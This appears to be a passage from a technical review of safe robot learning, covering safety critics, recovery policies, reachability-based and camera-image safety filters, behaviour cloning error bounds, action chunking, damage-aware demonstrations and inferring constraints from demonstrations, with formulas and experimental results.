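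The six simulated tasks were two open navigation tasks, a maze, a second maze that the robot saw only through camera images, and two tasks in which a gripper had to lift a red block without toppling its neighbours. In one of the block tasks, another arm swung through the workspace. The team ran each method ten times, comparing Recovery RL with an unconstrained policy and five safe methods, including SQRL, a fixed penalty and a multiplier. All the safe methods except the fixed penalty used the same pretrained critic, so differences in their results mostly reflect how they used the critic.

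The main score was the number of successes divided by the number of violations during training, with one added to each. Recovery RL scored between 2 and 20 times as high as the next best method. The earlier methods often completed the task about as many times but with many more violations. A ratio can hide many violations, since ten times as many successes with ten times as many violations gives nearly the same score. The separate counts suggest that this did not happen here, because Recovery RL was among the safest methods in every task and succeeded at least as many times as the next best method in all but the task with the swinging arm.

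Thananjeyan and colleagues tested two types of recovery policy. One was a network that output an action directly. The other used a learned model of the robot's motion to plan several steps ahead and chose the action sequence with the lowest total risk. Both did well at navigation, but only the planning version did well on the block tasks. They suspect that planning compensates for errors in the critic.

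The team also trained a physical robot, the da Vinci Research Kit, whose delicate, cable-driven surgical arms are hard to position precisely. Guided by overhead images of only 48 by 64 pixels, it had to bring the tip of its tool within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Recovery RL scored about three times as high as the multiplier method, and the unconstrained policy did worse still. Recovery RL also did best in a second test, where the robot had to stay out of an invisible zone. The team ran each method only three times, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

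Removing parts of the method one at a time in the simpler block task showed which ones mattered. Performance fell a lot without pretraining on staged violations, and much less without further updates to the critic and recovery policy during the task. The robot rarely succeeded when the log recorded the executed action instead of the proposed one. The main experiments used 20,000 recorded steps of staged data, but 1,000 worked well, and results became clearly worse only below that.

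The team also checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when violations happened. The table leaves out the two open navigation tasks, where Recovery RL almost never violated the constraint.

| Task | Staged steps | Steps in violation | Recovery already active, direct version | Recovery already active, planning version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83% | 86% |
| Maze from images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 72% | 58% |
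| Lifting a block | 20,000 | 363 | 95% | 98% |
| Lifting a block, moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 0% | not run |

In most of the simulated tasks, the critic had usually raised the alarm, but the recovery policy had failed to prevent the violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging because the same alarm could be used to call a human supervisor. But they count an alarm that comes too late as a failure of recovery. By that measure, the critic with γ = 0.5 in the braking example would look faultless, since recovery would be active at every crash. A supervisor called 0.1 m from the wall could not prevent the crash either. On the surgical robot, recovery was not active during any of the violations, so the critic was at fault there.

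Handing over control can also leave a robot stuck. Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simulated robot with an obstacle between it and its goal. The task policy drives the robot forward and the recovery policy drives it back, so it shuttles at the edge of the risky zone, sometimes even after training has finished. To address this, they add a reward for proposing actions that point in the same direction as the recovery action. The reward grows with the estimated risk.

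When the task policies were then tested alone, with recovery switched off, a policy trained without any protection had an average cost of 15.8. Training with recovery reduced this to 8.0, and the best version of the extra reward reduced it to 4.3, with slightly less task reward. A robot trained with the extra reward but without recovery still learned to be safer, but only gradually, so recovery remained necessary for safety early in training.

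### Overestimating risk on purpose

A mask or a handover fails if the critic rates a dangerous action as safe. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, therefore train the critic to overestimate risk. They add a term to the critic's training objective,

α (E_data[Q] − E_policy[Q]),

which the algorithm tries to make as small as possible. The first average is over actions in the recorded data and the second over actions that the current policy would choose in the same states. Making the term small raises the risk estimate for the policy's choices and lowers it for recorded actions. An action that the policy favours but that the data lack therefore ends up with a high risk estimate. The weight α sets the strength of this effect.

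The robot draws up to 100 actions from its policy and looks for one whose estimated risk, Q, is below a threshold. The threshold is (1 − γ) times the difference between χ, the acceptable probability of failure in a run, and the failure rate in the previous round. When the robot has been failing more often than χ allows, the threshold is negative, so the robot rejects every action with a positive risk estimate. It then takes the least risky action it has drawn.

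Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability of failure after each policy update. With high probability, it is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε_C/(1 − γ)².

Here ζ is the error in measuring the failure rate, and this error shrinks with more runs. Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates risk, δ limits how far the policy can change in one update, and ε_C is the largest average change in risk that the new policy's actions cause in any state. To keep the failure probability below χ, the overestimate has to outweigh both the measurement error and the effect of changing the policy. The proof also assumes that the algorithm solves each constrained update properly, but with a neural network it can only do so approximately.

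The bound can be very loose. Nobody can calculate ε_C before the update because it depends on the new policy, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues can guarantee only that it is at most 2. If ε_C is 2 and, for illustration, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 2,800, which makes the bound uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The formula is more useful for explaining why small policy updates and a pessimistic critic should help.

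The experiments give better evidence. In five simulated tasks, including driving round traps, pushing a block with a robot arm and walking on four legs, the method reduced failure rates during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task performance. Each result comes from four training runs. Stricter limits reduced failures but slowed learning. Even with χ set to 0, the robots failed quite a few times because the critic was inaccurate early in training. Failures then fell quickly and were below the chosen limit after about 500 runs. Some failures are inevitable when a robot starts with no data, because the critic learns about failure only from examples of it.

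### Predicting the smallest margin

Control theorists would ask a different question at 0.5 m from the wall. Instead of the probability that the current policy will crash, they would calculate how close the robot comes to the wall if it does its best from now on. Fisac and colleagues showed in 2019 how to learn the answer with RL. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, write the equation as

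V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max_a V(s′)},

where ℓ(s) is the signed distance to the obstacle and s′ is the state that action a leads to. The maximum picks the best available action, and the minimum preserves the closest approach, so V is the smallest clearance on the best possible path. If V is negative, the state belongs to the unavoidable-failure set.

In the braking example, the best action is to brake fully, so V is the current distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. At 0.4 m and 1 m/s, V is 0.15 m. At 0.2 m and the same speed, V is −0.05 m, meaning the robot would travel 0.05 m past the wall's surface if the wall did not stop it. At 1.5 m and 3 m/s, V is −0.75 m, so this critic handles speed correctly. It also needs no hand-tuned probability threshold, because the boundary is in principle at zero.

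Training still needs a discount to make the estimates settle. The discounted version is

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ℓ(s), max_a V(s′)}.

This mixes the present distance into the estimate, which makes it too optimistic when γ is low. For the doomed robot at 0.2 m, again at ten commands a second, γ = 0.8 gives V = +0.04, which wrongly counts as safe, while γ = 0.99 gives −0.045, close to the true −0.05. A reachability critic therefore needs a high γ, even though a high γ makes a probability critic's estimates less sharp. Engineers also set the alarm threshold somewhat above zero to allow for errors and delays.

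Nakamura and colleagues compared the two kinds of critic on a simulated task in which an arm lifts a green block from between two red ones. The arm could touch the red blocks, but toppling them was a violation. Both critics used the same learned scene model and failure detector, and both overrode the same task policy. Each version ran from 50 starting positions.

| Version | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a block | Did not finish |
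|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Reachability critic | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The reachability critic prevented only one more violation in 50 runs than the stricter SQRL critic. Its main advantage was that the arm still completed the task. The SQRL critic was very sensitive to its threshold, though the comparison may understate how well the original SQRL method works, since that method trains the critic and the task policy together.

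### Safety filters that work from camera images

Calculating a signed distance requires knowing where the obstacles are, and for a spill there may be no distance to measure. Nakamura and colleagues therefore calculate V inside a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. A classifier trained on labelled images replaces ℓ and marks latent states as safe or failed. The critic and its safety policy then train on the model's predictions, so this stage causes no new accidents. When the system is running, the model predicts the result of each proposed action, and the safety policy takes over if V for that result is too low. Nakamura and colleagues call the whole system a latent safety filter.

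The first test of the filter used a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, a task for which the correct answer could be calculated. The filter received only images and the car's heading. Its safety policy avoided a crash in 240 of 250 starting states where one was avoidable, compared with 246 for a critic trained on the car's true position.

In a hardware test, a Franka arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The team recorded 1,300 runs, made up of 1,000 random movements, 150 safe lifts and 150 spills, and labelled the failures by hand. They then tested the filter on a deliberately flawed policy. It was trained on demonstrations of people lifting the bag by the closed end, which spilled nothing because the team had secretly sealed the opening. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and three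 of those four spills were of a single sweet. The filter did not worsen a well-trained policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

The same filter worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a table covered with black cloth. It failed to prevent spills with M&M's bags, which are stiffer, although with one kind it began to intervene before the spill. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image network recognised the M&M's bags as bags, but the part of the model that predicts motion had learned only how Skittles bags move.

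Each of these filters enforces one fixed constraint. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user supply the constraint as a photograph, such as one of objects lying in a part of the table that should stay clear. The system replaces the yes-or-no classifier with a measure of how similar the current scene is to the photograph, and the constraint requires the two to stay sufficiently different. During training, any image in the data can serve as the forbidden scene, so one critic learns to handle many constraints.

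Conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from held-out examples, determines how different two images can be and still count as the same failure. The user labels pairs of images that count as the same failure, and the method picks a threshold that recognises at least a chosen share of these pairs, which was 90% in the main hardware setup. A higher share makes the robot keep further away from the failure.

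In hardware tests, a Franka arm swept small objects across a table with a brush. The team recorded 30 runs that pushed objects towards a forbidden region, each with its own photograph of the region, and replayed the commands with the filter on. Objects came closer than the set distance in under 2% of states. Three separate filters, each trained for one fixed region, did worse because many of the photographs showed places that matched none of the three. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the forbidden scene resembles something in the training images, which limits the filter's flexibility.

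### Where critics go wrong

A neural network outputs a risk estimate for any action, including those absent from its training data. Training doesn't correct the estimates for absent actions, so a low one may mean only that the data contain no examples of the action failing. Srinivasan and colleagues left this problem to later work. Thananjeyan and colleagues took the simple precaution of training two critics and using the higher estimate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues address the problem more directly, because they deliberately overestimate the risk of actions that the policy is likely to choose but that are missing from the data.

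World models add another source of error. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained one on images of a car that never entered a forbidden rectangle. When they used the model to predict a drive into the rectangle, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A critic trained in such a model learns that driving into the rectangle is harmless. Missing data can also make a critic too cautious. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on a car that only drove straight or turned left, the critic classified failure as unavoidable in states where a right turn was the only escape.

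Seo and colleagues respond by treating uncertainty itself as a failure. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the predictions disagree. Some of the spread comes from real randomness, such as a slipping wheel, and more data would not remove it. They therefore subtract the networks' average individual uncertainty from the uncertainty of all their predictions combined, which leaves the part due to lack of knowledge. If this number, u, exceeds a threshold ε, the transition counts as a failure. The margin becomes

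min{ℓ, κ(ε − u)},

where κ is a scaling factor. The critic then steers away from unfamiliar situations in advance, just as it steers away from walls. Seo and colleagues tested this in simulation and on a Franka arm, including a game of Jenga in which a person controlled the arm remotely. They report that the filter detected risky situations early and offered safe, familiar actions instead.

They also set ε with conformal prediction, which guarantees a limit on false alarms, where the filter rejects a familiar transition. It doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch an unfamiliar one, because the calibration data contain no examples of those. If all the networks make the same mistake, u stays low and the filter lets the action through. Tetteh and Fleming's 2026 racing experiment, by contrast, gave less weight to uncertain danger ratings. That suits a multiplier, which depends on a reliable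 average over many images, but a filter that did the same could discount the only warning of a crash.

A critic's accuracy also depends on the policy that produced its data. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that data from early, reckless policies make a critic overestimate the risk of failure, because even a careful action looks dangerous if the robot then does something rash. They therefore train the critic on data the robot collects with the mask on, and keep a separate store of recent runs for this purpose.

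In the one direct comparison, Wang and colleagues trained one critic on entirely random movement and another on the recovery policy's own behaviour, using a simulated navigation task based on Safety Gym. Robots using the random-movement critic collected more reward and had fewer violations. That critic's risk estimates fell off evenly in every direction around an obstacle, while the other's were lopsided, probably because a policy trained to avoid obstacles produces few examples of approaching them from every side. Random movement may provide good data on an open floor but poor data on a narrow bridge, where almost any random policy would fall off and the critic would forbid crossing. None of these studies tested both settings.

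Failures are also rare in most data. Even in the recordings that Thananjeyan and colleagues staged to show failures in their block task, only 363 of 20,000 steps were violations. A yes-or-no label gives no information about near misses, so the critic has to estimate the danger of every earlier state by passing values backwards, and errors can build up as it does. Where someone can measure the distance to an obstacle, a reachability critic avoids part of this problem, because ℓ is informative at every step. The similarity measure in AnySafe does the same for images, but Agrawal and colleagues needed 300 runs with labelled object positions to train it on hardware. They calibrated only the similarity measure. Their guarantee doesn't cover the critic's own errors, because correcting for those would require knowing from which states failure is truly unavoidable.

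## Copying safe demonstrations

With penalties and safety critics, someone has to define a cost function or label failures, and the robot has to collide with things, at least in simulation, before it learns to avoid them. Supporters of imitation think a robot can skip both steps by learning from recordings of a careful person driving it. That person slows down near a child, leaves a hand's width beside a vase and reaches into a shelf from the side with more room, often without being able to state a rule for any of it. Training on the recordings causes no crashes, and a policy that copies these habits closely enough should be equally careful. An expert who always keeps 50 mm of clearance shows the robot that distance directly, whereas Hao's contact penalty left a simulated arm less than 10 mm.

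Many of today's most capable robot policies also learn by imitation. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers now train general-purpose vision-language-action models by cloning large collections of human demonstrations.

### What the loss measures

Behaviour cloning treats imitation as supervised learning. Given N recorded pairs of an observation oᵢ and the expert's action aᵢ, a simple version looks for the policy π that minimises the average squared error

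L(π) = (1/N) Σ ‖π(oᵢ) − aᵢ‖².

Policies that output a probability for each action instead maximise the sum of log π(aᵢ | oᵢ). When π is a Gaussian with fixed variance, the two objectives have the same solution.

Neither objective includes obstacles. Suppose each action is a target position for the gripper, and the expert moves the gripper past a glass with 8 mm to spare. A policy that aims 1 cm too far from the glass clears it by 18 mm, while one that aims 1 cm too close knocks it over. Each error adds 1 cm² to the sum of squared errors.

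Because the loss is averaged over all steps, training can even favour the more dangerous policy. Over 100 steps, a policy that is 5 mm off at every step has a loss of 0.25 cm² and never touches the glass. Another policy that matches the expert exactly for 99 steps, then aims 3 cm too close to the glass as it passes, has a loss of only 0.09 cm².

An engineer could give more weight to the steps near the glass, but would then have to specify which errors are dangerous, which imitation was supposed to make unnecessary. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, observe that earlier interactive imitation methods neither need nor benefit from information about the cost of actions. This is convenient when the cost can't be specified, but it also means that these methods can't use the cost when it is known.

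Squared error causes another problem when experts disagree. If half the demonstrations pass a post on the left and half on the right, the action with the lowest loss is the average, which steers the robot into the post. Generative policies, such as diffusion policies, avoid this by turning random noise into a sample from the distribution of expert actions, so the robot can pass on either side.

### How small errors build up

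The robot learns from recordings of states the expert chose, but its own actions determine where it goes. Suppose an expert always drives down the middle of a corridor. A small steering error takes the robot slightly to one side, where it has fewer examples to copy and is likely to make a larger error. By the time it is 20 cm from the wall, it has no example of how to steer back. A more careful expert makes this worse, because the recordings then contain fewer recoveries to copy.

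Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the length of the task. Let T be the number of steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the average probability of a wrong action in the states that the expert visits. Writing J for the expected total cost and π* for the expert, the bound is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT².

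The square appears because there are T chances to make a first mistake, and each mistake can spoil all the steps that remain.

For example, a robot that receives ten commands a second takes T = 100 steps in a ten-second drive. Suppose its policy picks a wrong action once in a thousand steps and the robot never gets back on course after a wrong action. The bound allows up to 10 extra units of cost, and the robot spends an average of 4.9 steps off course. If the drive lasts twice as long, the average rises to 18.8 steps, nearly four times as many.

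The share of runs with a mistake grows more slowly, from 9.5% to 18.1%. If the expert never collides, a cloned policy can collide only after it first departs from the expert's actions, so the share of its runs with a collision is at most εT. The quadratic growth therefore applies to quantities that accumulate during a run, such as time spent scraping along a wall, not to the share of runs with a collision.

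### Asking the expert about the robot's own mistakes

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation), a method for collecting the missing examples. It starts by cloning ordinary demonstrations. The robot then runs the resulting policy, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action they would have taken there. The algorithm adds these labels to the existing data, trains a new policy on everything and repeats. It finally keeps the policy that does best in validation. In early rounds the expert can control some of the steps, because a poor policy might otherwise lead the robot mostly into states that a better one would never reach.

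If a policy has an error rate of ε in the states that it visits itself, the bound becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. If the expert can always recover within five steps, u is at most 5. The example policy's extra cost would then be at most 0.5 units over 100 steps and 1 unit over 200.

This improvement holds only if the robot can recover from its mistakes. When the braking robot is 0.25 m from the wall at 1 m/s, one missed command puts it in the unavoidable-failure set, where even a perfect expert can't prevent the crash. If it then stays pressed against the wall, u can be as large as the number of steps left, and the bound is quadratic again. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that u can grow with T in the worst case.

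The two values of ε also measure different things. Cloning's ε measures error only on the expert's own route, whereas DAgger's also includes error in awkward states, where the expert may be harder to match. The proof that DAgger finds a good policy assumes enough rounds of training, roughly in proportion to uT, and a strongly convex loss, which training a neural network generally does not involve.

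DAgger is also less safe than learning from recordings, because a half-trained policy has to control the robot while the expert watches or labels. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., where crashes do no physical damage. On hardware, a person can take over before a crash.

### When actions are continuous

Both bounds count an action as wrong unless it equals the expert's exactly. This works when the robot chooses between a few discrete actions, such as four buttons, but motor commands are real numbers. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that after n examples a policy can be within about 1/n of the expert on average and still almost never match it exactly. ε is then 1, and the cloning bound becomes T², which is higher than the maximum possible cost of T.

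Small copying errors can grow exponentially even on a stable robot, where the effect of a nudge dies away by itself. Simchowitz and colleagues prove this by constructing problems in which the robot is stable with or without the expert in control, and the expert's actions vary smoothly with the state. On these problems, any method that learns a smooth, deterministic policy from expert data alone can end up with an error that grows at least as fast as 1.05^T over T steps, until it reaches a ceiling. That is a factor of about 130 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200. The result also covers offline RL, and inverse RL without further interaction.

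A simplified version of their argument shows why. Suppose a robot's sideways error grows by 10% at each step unless the policy corrects it. In one version of the robot the error stays on the same side, and in the other it switches sides at every step. The expert never has any error, so recordings from the two versions look identical. A smooth policy responds to a small error x with a correction of about kx, which multiplies the error by k + 1.1 in one version and k − 1.1 in the other. Whatever k is, at least one of these factors has a magnitude of 1.1 or more, so in at least one version a 1 mm error grows to 117 mm or more within 50 steps.

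This simplified robot is unstable when left alone. In the stable problems of the main theorem, doing nothing would keep the error small, but a smooth policy that copies the expert's other actions must also respond to the error, and it may respond in the wrong way. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a problem, random commands led to less error than any of the learned policies. The cloned policy's error in use rose during training even as its loss on held-out demonstrations fell.

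These are worst cases, and they depend on the learner not knowing how the robot moves. An engineer with a good model of the robot's motion could consider only policies that keep it stable. Better data also helps, since Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids exponential error growth if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path and the expert reliably corrects deviations. In the corridor, such data would show the expert steering back from both sides.

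### What action chunks and generative policies repair

Most current policies use action chunking, meaning they predict several actions from one observation and carry out some or all of them before taking another observation. Lazzati and colleagues found that chunking raised the success rate of diffusion policies from 68.9% to 89.2% across 90 simulated household tasks, and from 28.0% to 75.2% on a difficult task that involves hanging up a tool.

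Chunking helps partly because the later actions in a chunk depend on an observation from before the most recent errors. Lazzati and colleagues tested this with policies that choose a new action at every step but base it on an old observation. These policies reached 94.0% on the 90 household tasks, better than chunking, but only 51.6% on the tool task. They attribute most of chunking's remaining benefit to an effect like averaging several models, since a chunked policy learns to predict each action from many different earlier observations.

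When motion is smooth and predictable, acting on old observations provably slows the worst-case growth of errors over T steps from 2^T to (k + 1)^(T/k), where k is the chunk length or delay. Over 20 steps with k = 10, the factor falls from about a million to 121. The proof requires the policy to predict the expert's later actions accurately from the old observation.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that sufficiently long chunks keep a learned policy stable if the robot is stable without feedback. To test this condition, Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added an error about as large as the policies typically make to one action in twelve simulated manipulation tasks, then tracked the deviation over 24 steps with no new observations.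 The deviation clearly shrank for at most 5.5% of the starting points in any task, and clearly grew for 3% to 31%, depending on the task. For most of the remaining starting points, it changed by less than a factor of two.

Having the policy take a new observation at every step often stopped the error from growing but rarely reduced it. Goyal suggests that cloning gives a policy little training in recovery and recommends adding disturbed states, with corrections for them, to the data. Zhang and colleagues analyse one such method, adding noise to some of the expert's runs so that the recordings show how the expert corrects for it.

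Generative policies can help even when there is only one right way to do the task. In the simplified example, the policy could choose at random between the two possible corrections. Half the time it would pick the right one, and the error would disappear. But each wrong guess multiplies the error by 2.2. There is a one-in-eight chance of three wrong guesses in a row, which would turn a 1 mm error into nearly 11 mm. That risk may be acceptable on an open floor but not beside a glass. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations, a diffusion policy had less error than ordinary cloning, and chunking reduced it further.

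None of these changes adds a constraint to the loss, and chunking also creates a hazard. If the braking robot moves at 1 m/s and carries out ten commands at a time, at ten commands a second, it travels 1 m between observations. It can stop within 0.25 m, but it could still hit a person who stepped in front of it between observations. Engineers can steer a diffusion policy's samples away from known obstacles, but the obstacle information then comes from outside the demonstrations.

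### Careful and careless demonstrations

Even a perfect copy is only as careful as its demonstrations. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, studied this with a simulator add-on that tracks damage. Every object starts with a health of 100. For contact, the add-on calculates a load

αF∥ + βF⊥,

where F∥ is the contact force along the direction in which the object is accelerating, as in an impact, and F⊥ is the rest, as in a squeeze. At each time step, health falls by Λ times the amount by which the load exceeds a threshold. A wineglass has α = 1, β = 0.5, a threshold of 15 and Λ = 100. An impact of 15.05 therefore costs it 5 points, and an impact of 16 destroys it. Heat and spilled water also cause damage.

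People controlled a simulated robot remotely to record five tasks: putting a cereal box on a shelf among fragile objects, lifting an egg, pouring water near a laptop, adding wood to a fire and wiping a counter. For half the demonstrations of each task, the operators saw live health bars. For the other half they saw only the video. The team then trained policies on five versions of the data:

- all the demonstrations
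- only those recorded with health bars
- only those recorded without health bars
- all the demonstrations except those in which any object's health fell below 95
- all the demonstrations, minus individual moments that led to significant damage within the next eight steps

Balaji and colleagues tested each policy in 30 runs per task. They counted a completed run as safe if every object's health stayed above 95. The policy trained on all the counter-wiping demonstrations completed the task every time but did so safely in only 35% of runs. Across the five tasks, policies trained on the three versions of the data that used damage information completed tasks safely substantially more often, with little loss in overall completion. On the shelving task, the policy trained on filtered demonstrations stayed on the side away from the fragile objects more often, even though it had to push against a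 paper bag there.

The team transferred two shelving policies and two pouring policies to a real Franka arm and ran each policy ten times. The table combines the results from both tasks. An observer judged safety by looking for damage, such as toppled objects or water on the laptop.

| Training demonstrations | Completed | Completed safely | Unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded without health bars | 14 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
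| All, after removing damaging ones | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The difference is large for so few trials and supports the view that demonstrations can teach care. It does not show how much of the improvement came from filtering, because the filtered data also included runs recorded with health bars. The results also weaken the claim that imitation needs no cost function. The operators were presumably trying to do the tasks well, but without health bars they recorded enough careless contact to produce unsafe policies. Operators may not know they have caused damage if they can't feel an impact or if an object falls out of view. To find the careless recordings, Balaji and colleagues needed a damage model, and someone had to set its thresholds for each kind of object.

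The same damage signal can correct a policy after cloning. For a task that involved moving a cup of water, the team cloned a policy from 25 safe and 25 unsafe demonstrations. It always completed the task, but only 20% of its runs were safe. After further RL training with a penalty for damage, all of its runs were safe. A similar correction to a shelving policy raised safe completions only from 13% to 33%.

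A model trained on a large collection of demonstrations can still cause damage. GR00T, one such vision-language-action model, was tested without further training. It opened a simulated microwave door in 92% of runs but avoided all damage in only 4%.

### Collisions behind a success score

When Pham and colleagues allowed sliding, many of the successful navigation runs included contact. For the typical policy, the first contact in those runs came between a third and a half of the way through. When the team switched sliding off, 44% to 91% of the successes with contact became failures, compared with 11% to 42% of those without contact.

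Pham and colleagues then tested whether the policies' outputs could predict collisions, using a score on which 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. Measures of a policy's confidence and its readiness to stop scored between 0.30 and 0.67, while a simple calculation of clearance from depth images scored between 0.76 and 0.83. The policies rated a safe option almost as highly as a dangerous one in at most 4% of risky decisions on the main set of routes. The networks may still represent obstacles internally, even though their outputs predicted collisions poorly.

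The team therefore added a collision guard that doesn't use those scores. Before each forward step, it checks whether the step would leave less than 5 cm of clearance and whether the robot has already got stuck moving forward from the same position and heading. If either is true, the guard normally turns the robot towards the nearest clear direction, moves it one step and returns control to the policy. It allows some flagged steps so that false alarms don't trap the robot.

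The guard was tested on five policies. CMA is a recurrent network, StreamVLN and OmniNav are vision-language-action models, and ETPNav and ETP-R1 plan routes between waypoints. The table gives results with sliding switched off. A clean success is one with no contact.

| Policy | Success, no guard | Success, guard | Clean success, no guard | Clean success, guard | Fewer collision steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
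| ETP-R1 | 50.5% | 57.4% | 29.1% | 39.2% | 83% |
| ETPNav | 41.5% | 52.2% | 28.3% | 37.9% | 86% |
| OmniNav | 31.4% | 60.7% | 16.2% | 27.0% | 62% |
| StreamVLN | 27.7% | 50.1% | 22.8% | 29.7% | 97% |
| CMA | 12.1% | 24.7% | 9.3% | 12.7% | 98% |

Most of the extra successes came from runs in which the robot had previously got stuck. In tests on ETP-R1, the memory of blocked positions alone produced the full gain in success but no gain in clean successes, and the clearance check alone produced the full gain in clean successes. With sliding switched on, the guard barely changed success rates in the four policies tested, but the share of runs that ended in a clean success rose by 4 to 12 percentage points.

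Even with the guard, about a third of ETP-R1's successful runs included collisions. When Pham and colleagues replaced the guard's two checks with the simulator's map of where the robot could move, collision-free successes rose from 39.2% to 61.3% of runs, so most of the remaining collisions came from failures to detect obstacles. They have not tried the guard on a physical robot.

The experiment shows that a rule that uses no training data can prevent many collisions that the policies had not learned to avoid. It cannot establish that imitation caused the collisions, because the team used already trained policies and did not compare training methods.

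## Inferring the constraint from demonstrations

Behaviour cloning reproduces what an expert did, so it helps little with a task that nobody demonstrated. Inverse constraint learning aims to infer the rule behind the behaviour so that a robot can reuse it in other tasks. For example, a robot that infers from recorded deliveries that the expert was avoiding a glass cabinet can also avoid the cabinet when mopping the floor. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, describe a kitchen robot that should not break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table.

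An explicit constraint also has practical advantages over cloned behavior because engineers can inspect it before the robot moves, and a planner, an RL algorithm or a safety filter can enforce it.

### What a detour reveals

Inferring a constraint from demonstrations requires some knowledge of what the expert was trying to achieve. If the expert passed up a more efficient route to the goal, something on that route was probably forbidden.

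For example, suppose a robot has to cross a floor divided into three rows of five cells, from the left end of the middle row to the right end. It can move up, down, left or right, and each move costs 1. The straight route takes four moves, but the expert goes up to the top row, along it and back down, which takes six. If the expert always picks the cheapest permitted route, at least one of the three cells between start and goal must be forbidden. The demonstration does not show which of the three are forbidden, and seven combinations would explain the detour.

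In a second task, the expert starts in the second cell of the middle row and has to reach the fourth. The direct path through the centre cell takes two moves, but the expert again goes through the row above, which takes four. The second and fourth cells are safe, since the expert stood in both, so the centre cell must be the forbidden one.

The demonstrations don't show which cells in the bottom row are safe, because a route along the bottom would be exactly as good for the expert as one along the top. All 32 combinations of safe and forbidden cells in that row fit both demonstrations. A robot that treats every unvisited cell as forbidden will avoid the centre, but it will also avoid the bottom row, which may be safe.

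### Cells that must be forbidden

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) turned this reasoning into an algorithm in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. The algorithm requires the expert's cost function and a model of how the robot moves. For each demonstration, it generates other trajectories that the robot could carry out and that reach the same goal at lower cost. Each of these must break the unknown constraint somewhere. To find them, the algorithm starts from one lower-cost trajectory, changes it by a random amount in a random direction, keeps the result if it is still feasible and has a lower cost than the demonstration, and repeats.

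It then divides the space into cells and looks for a label O(z) for each cell z, where 1 means forbidden and 0 means safe. The labels have to satisfy two conditions:

- Σ O(z) = 0 over the cells of every demonstrated trajectory
- Σ O(z) ≥ 1 over the cells of every cheaper trajectory

Usually many labellings fit the demonstrations. To find the cells that are certainly forbidden, the algorithm assumes that one cell is safe and checks whether any labelling still fits. If none does, that cell must be forbidden. On the example floor, this test would identify the centre cell as forbidden after the second demonstration and leave the bottom row undecided.

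Chou and colleagues tried the idea on a grid of five by five cells with a U-shaped forbidden region. Before any demonstrations, there were 2²⁵ possible constraints, or about 34 million. Four demonstrations cut that to 256 when the algorithm used only the cells the expert had visited, and to 3 when it also used trajectories that score better than the expert's on the task objective. Further demonstrations could not separate the last three, because two cells were still uncertain and no task in that grid has a better-scoring route that passes through only one of them.

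If a trajectory scores better on the task objective than the demonstration but differs from it in twenty places, it is weak evidence of what is forbidden, because any of the twenty could be the violation. The algorithm therefore varies short segments and keeps the rest of the demonstration fixed. If only one point has changed, that point must be the forbidden one.

Even so, the algorithm can prove a state forbidden only if it lies within Δx of the forbidden region's edge, where Δx is the farthest the robot can move in one step. For a robot that moves up to 10 cm per step, this is at most the outer 10 cm of a wall, and often less. When the objective is to minimize path length, the long straight side of an obstacle yields no evidence, because dipping into the wall and out again never shortens a path.

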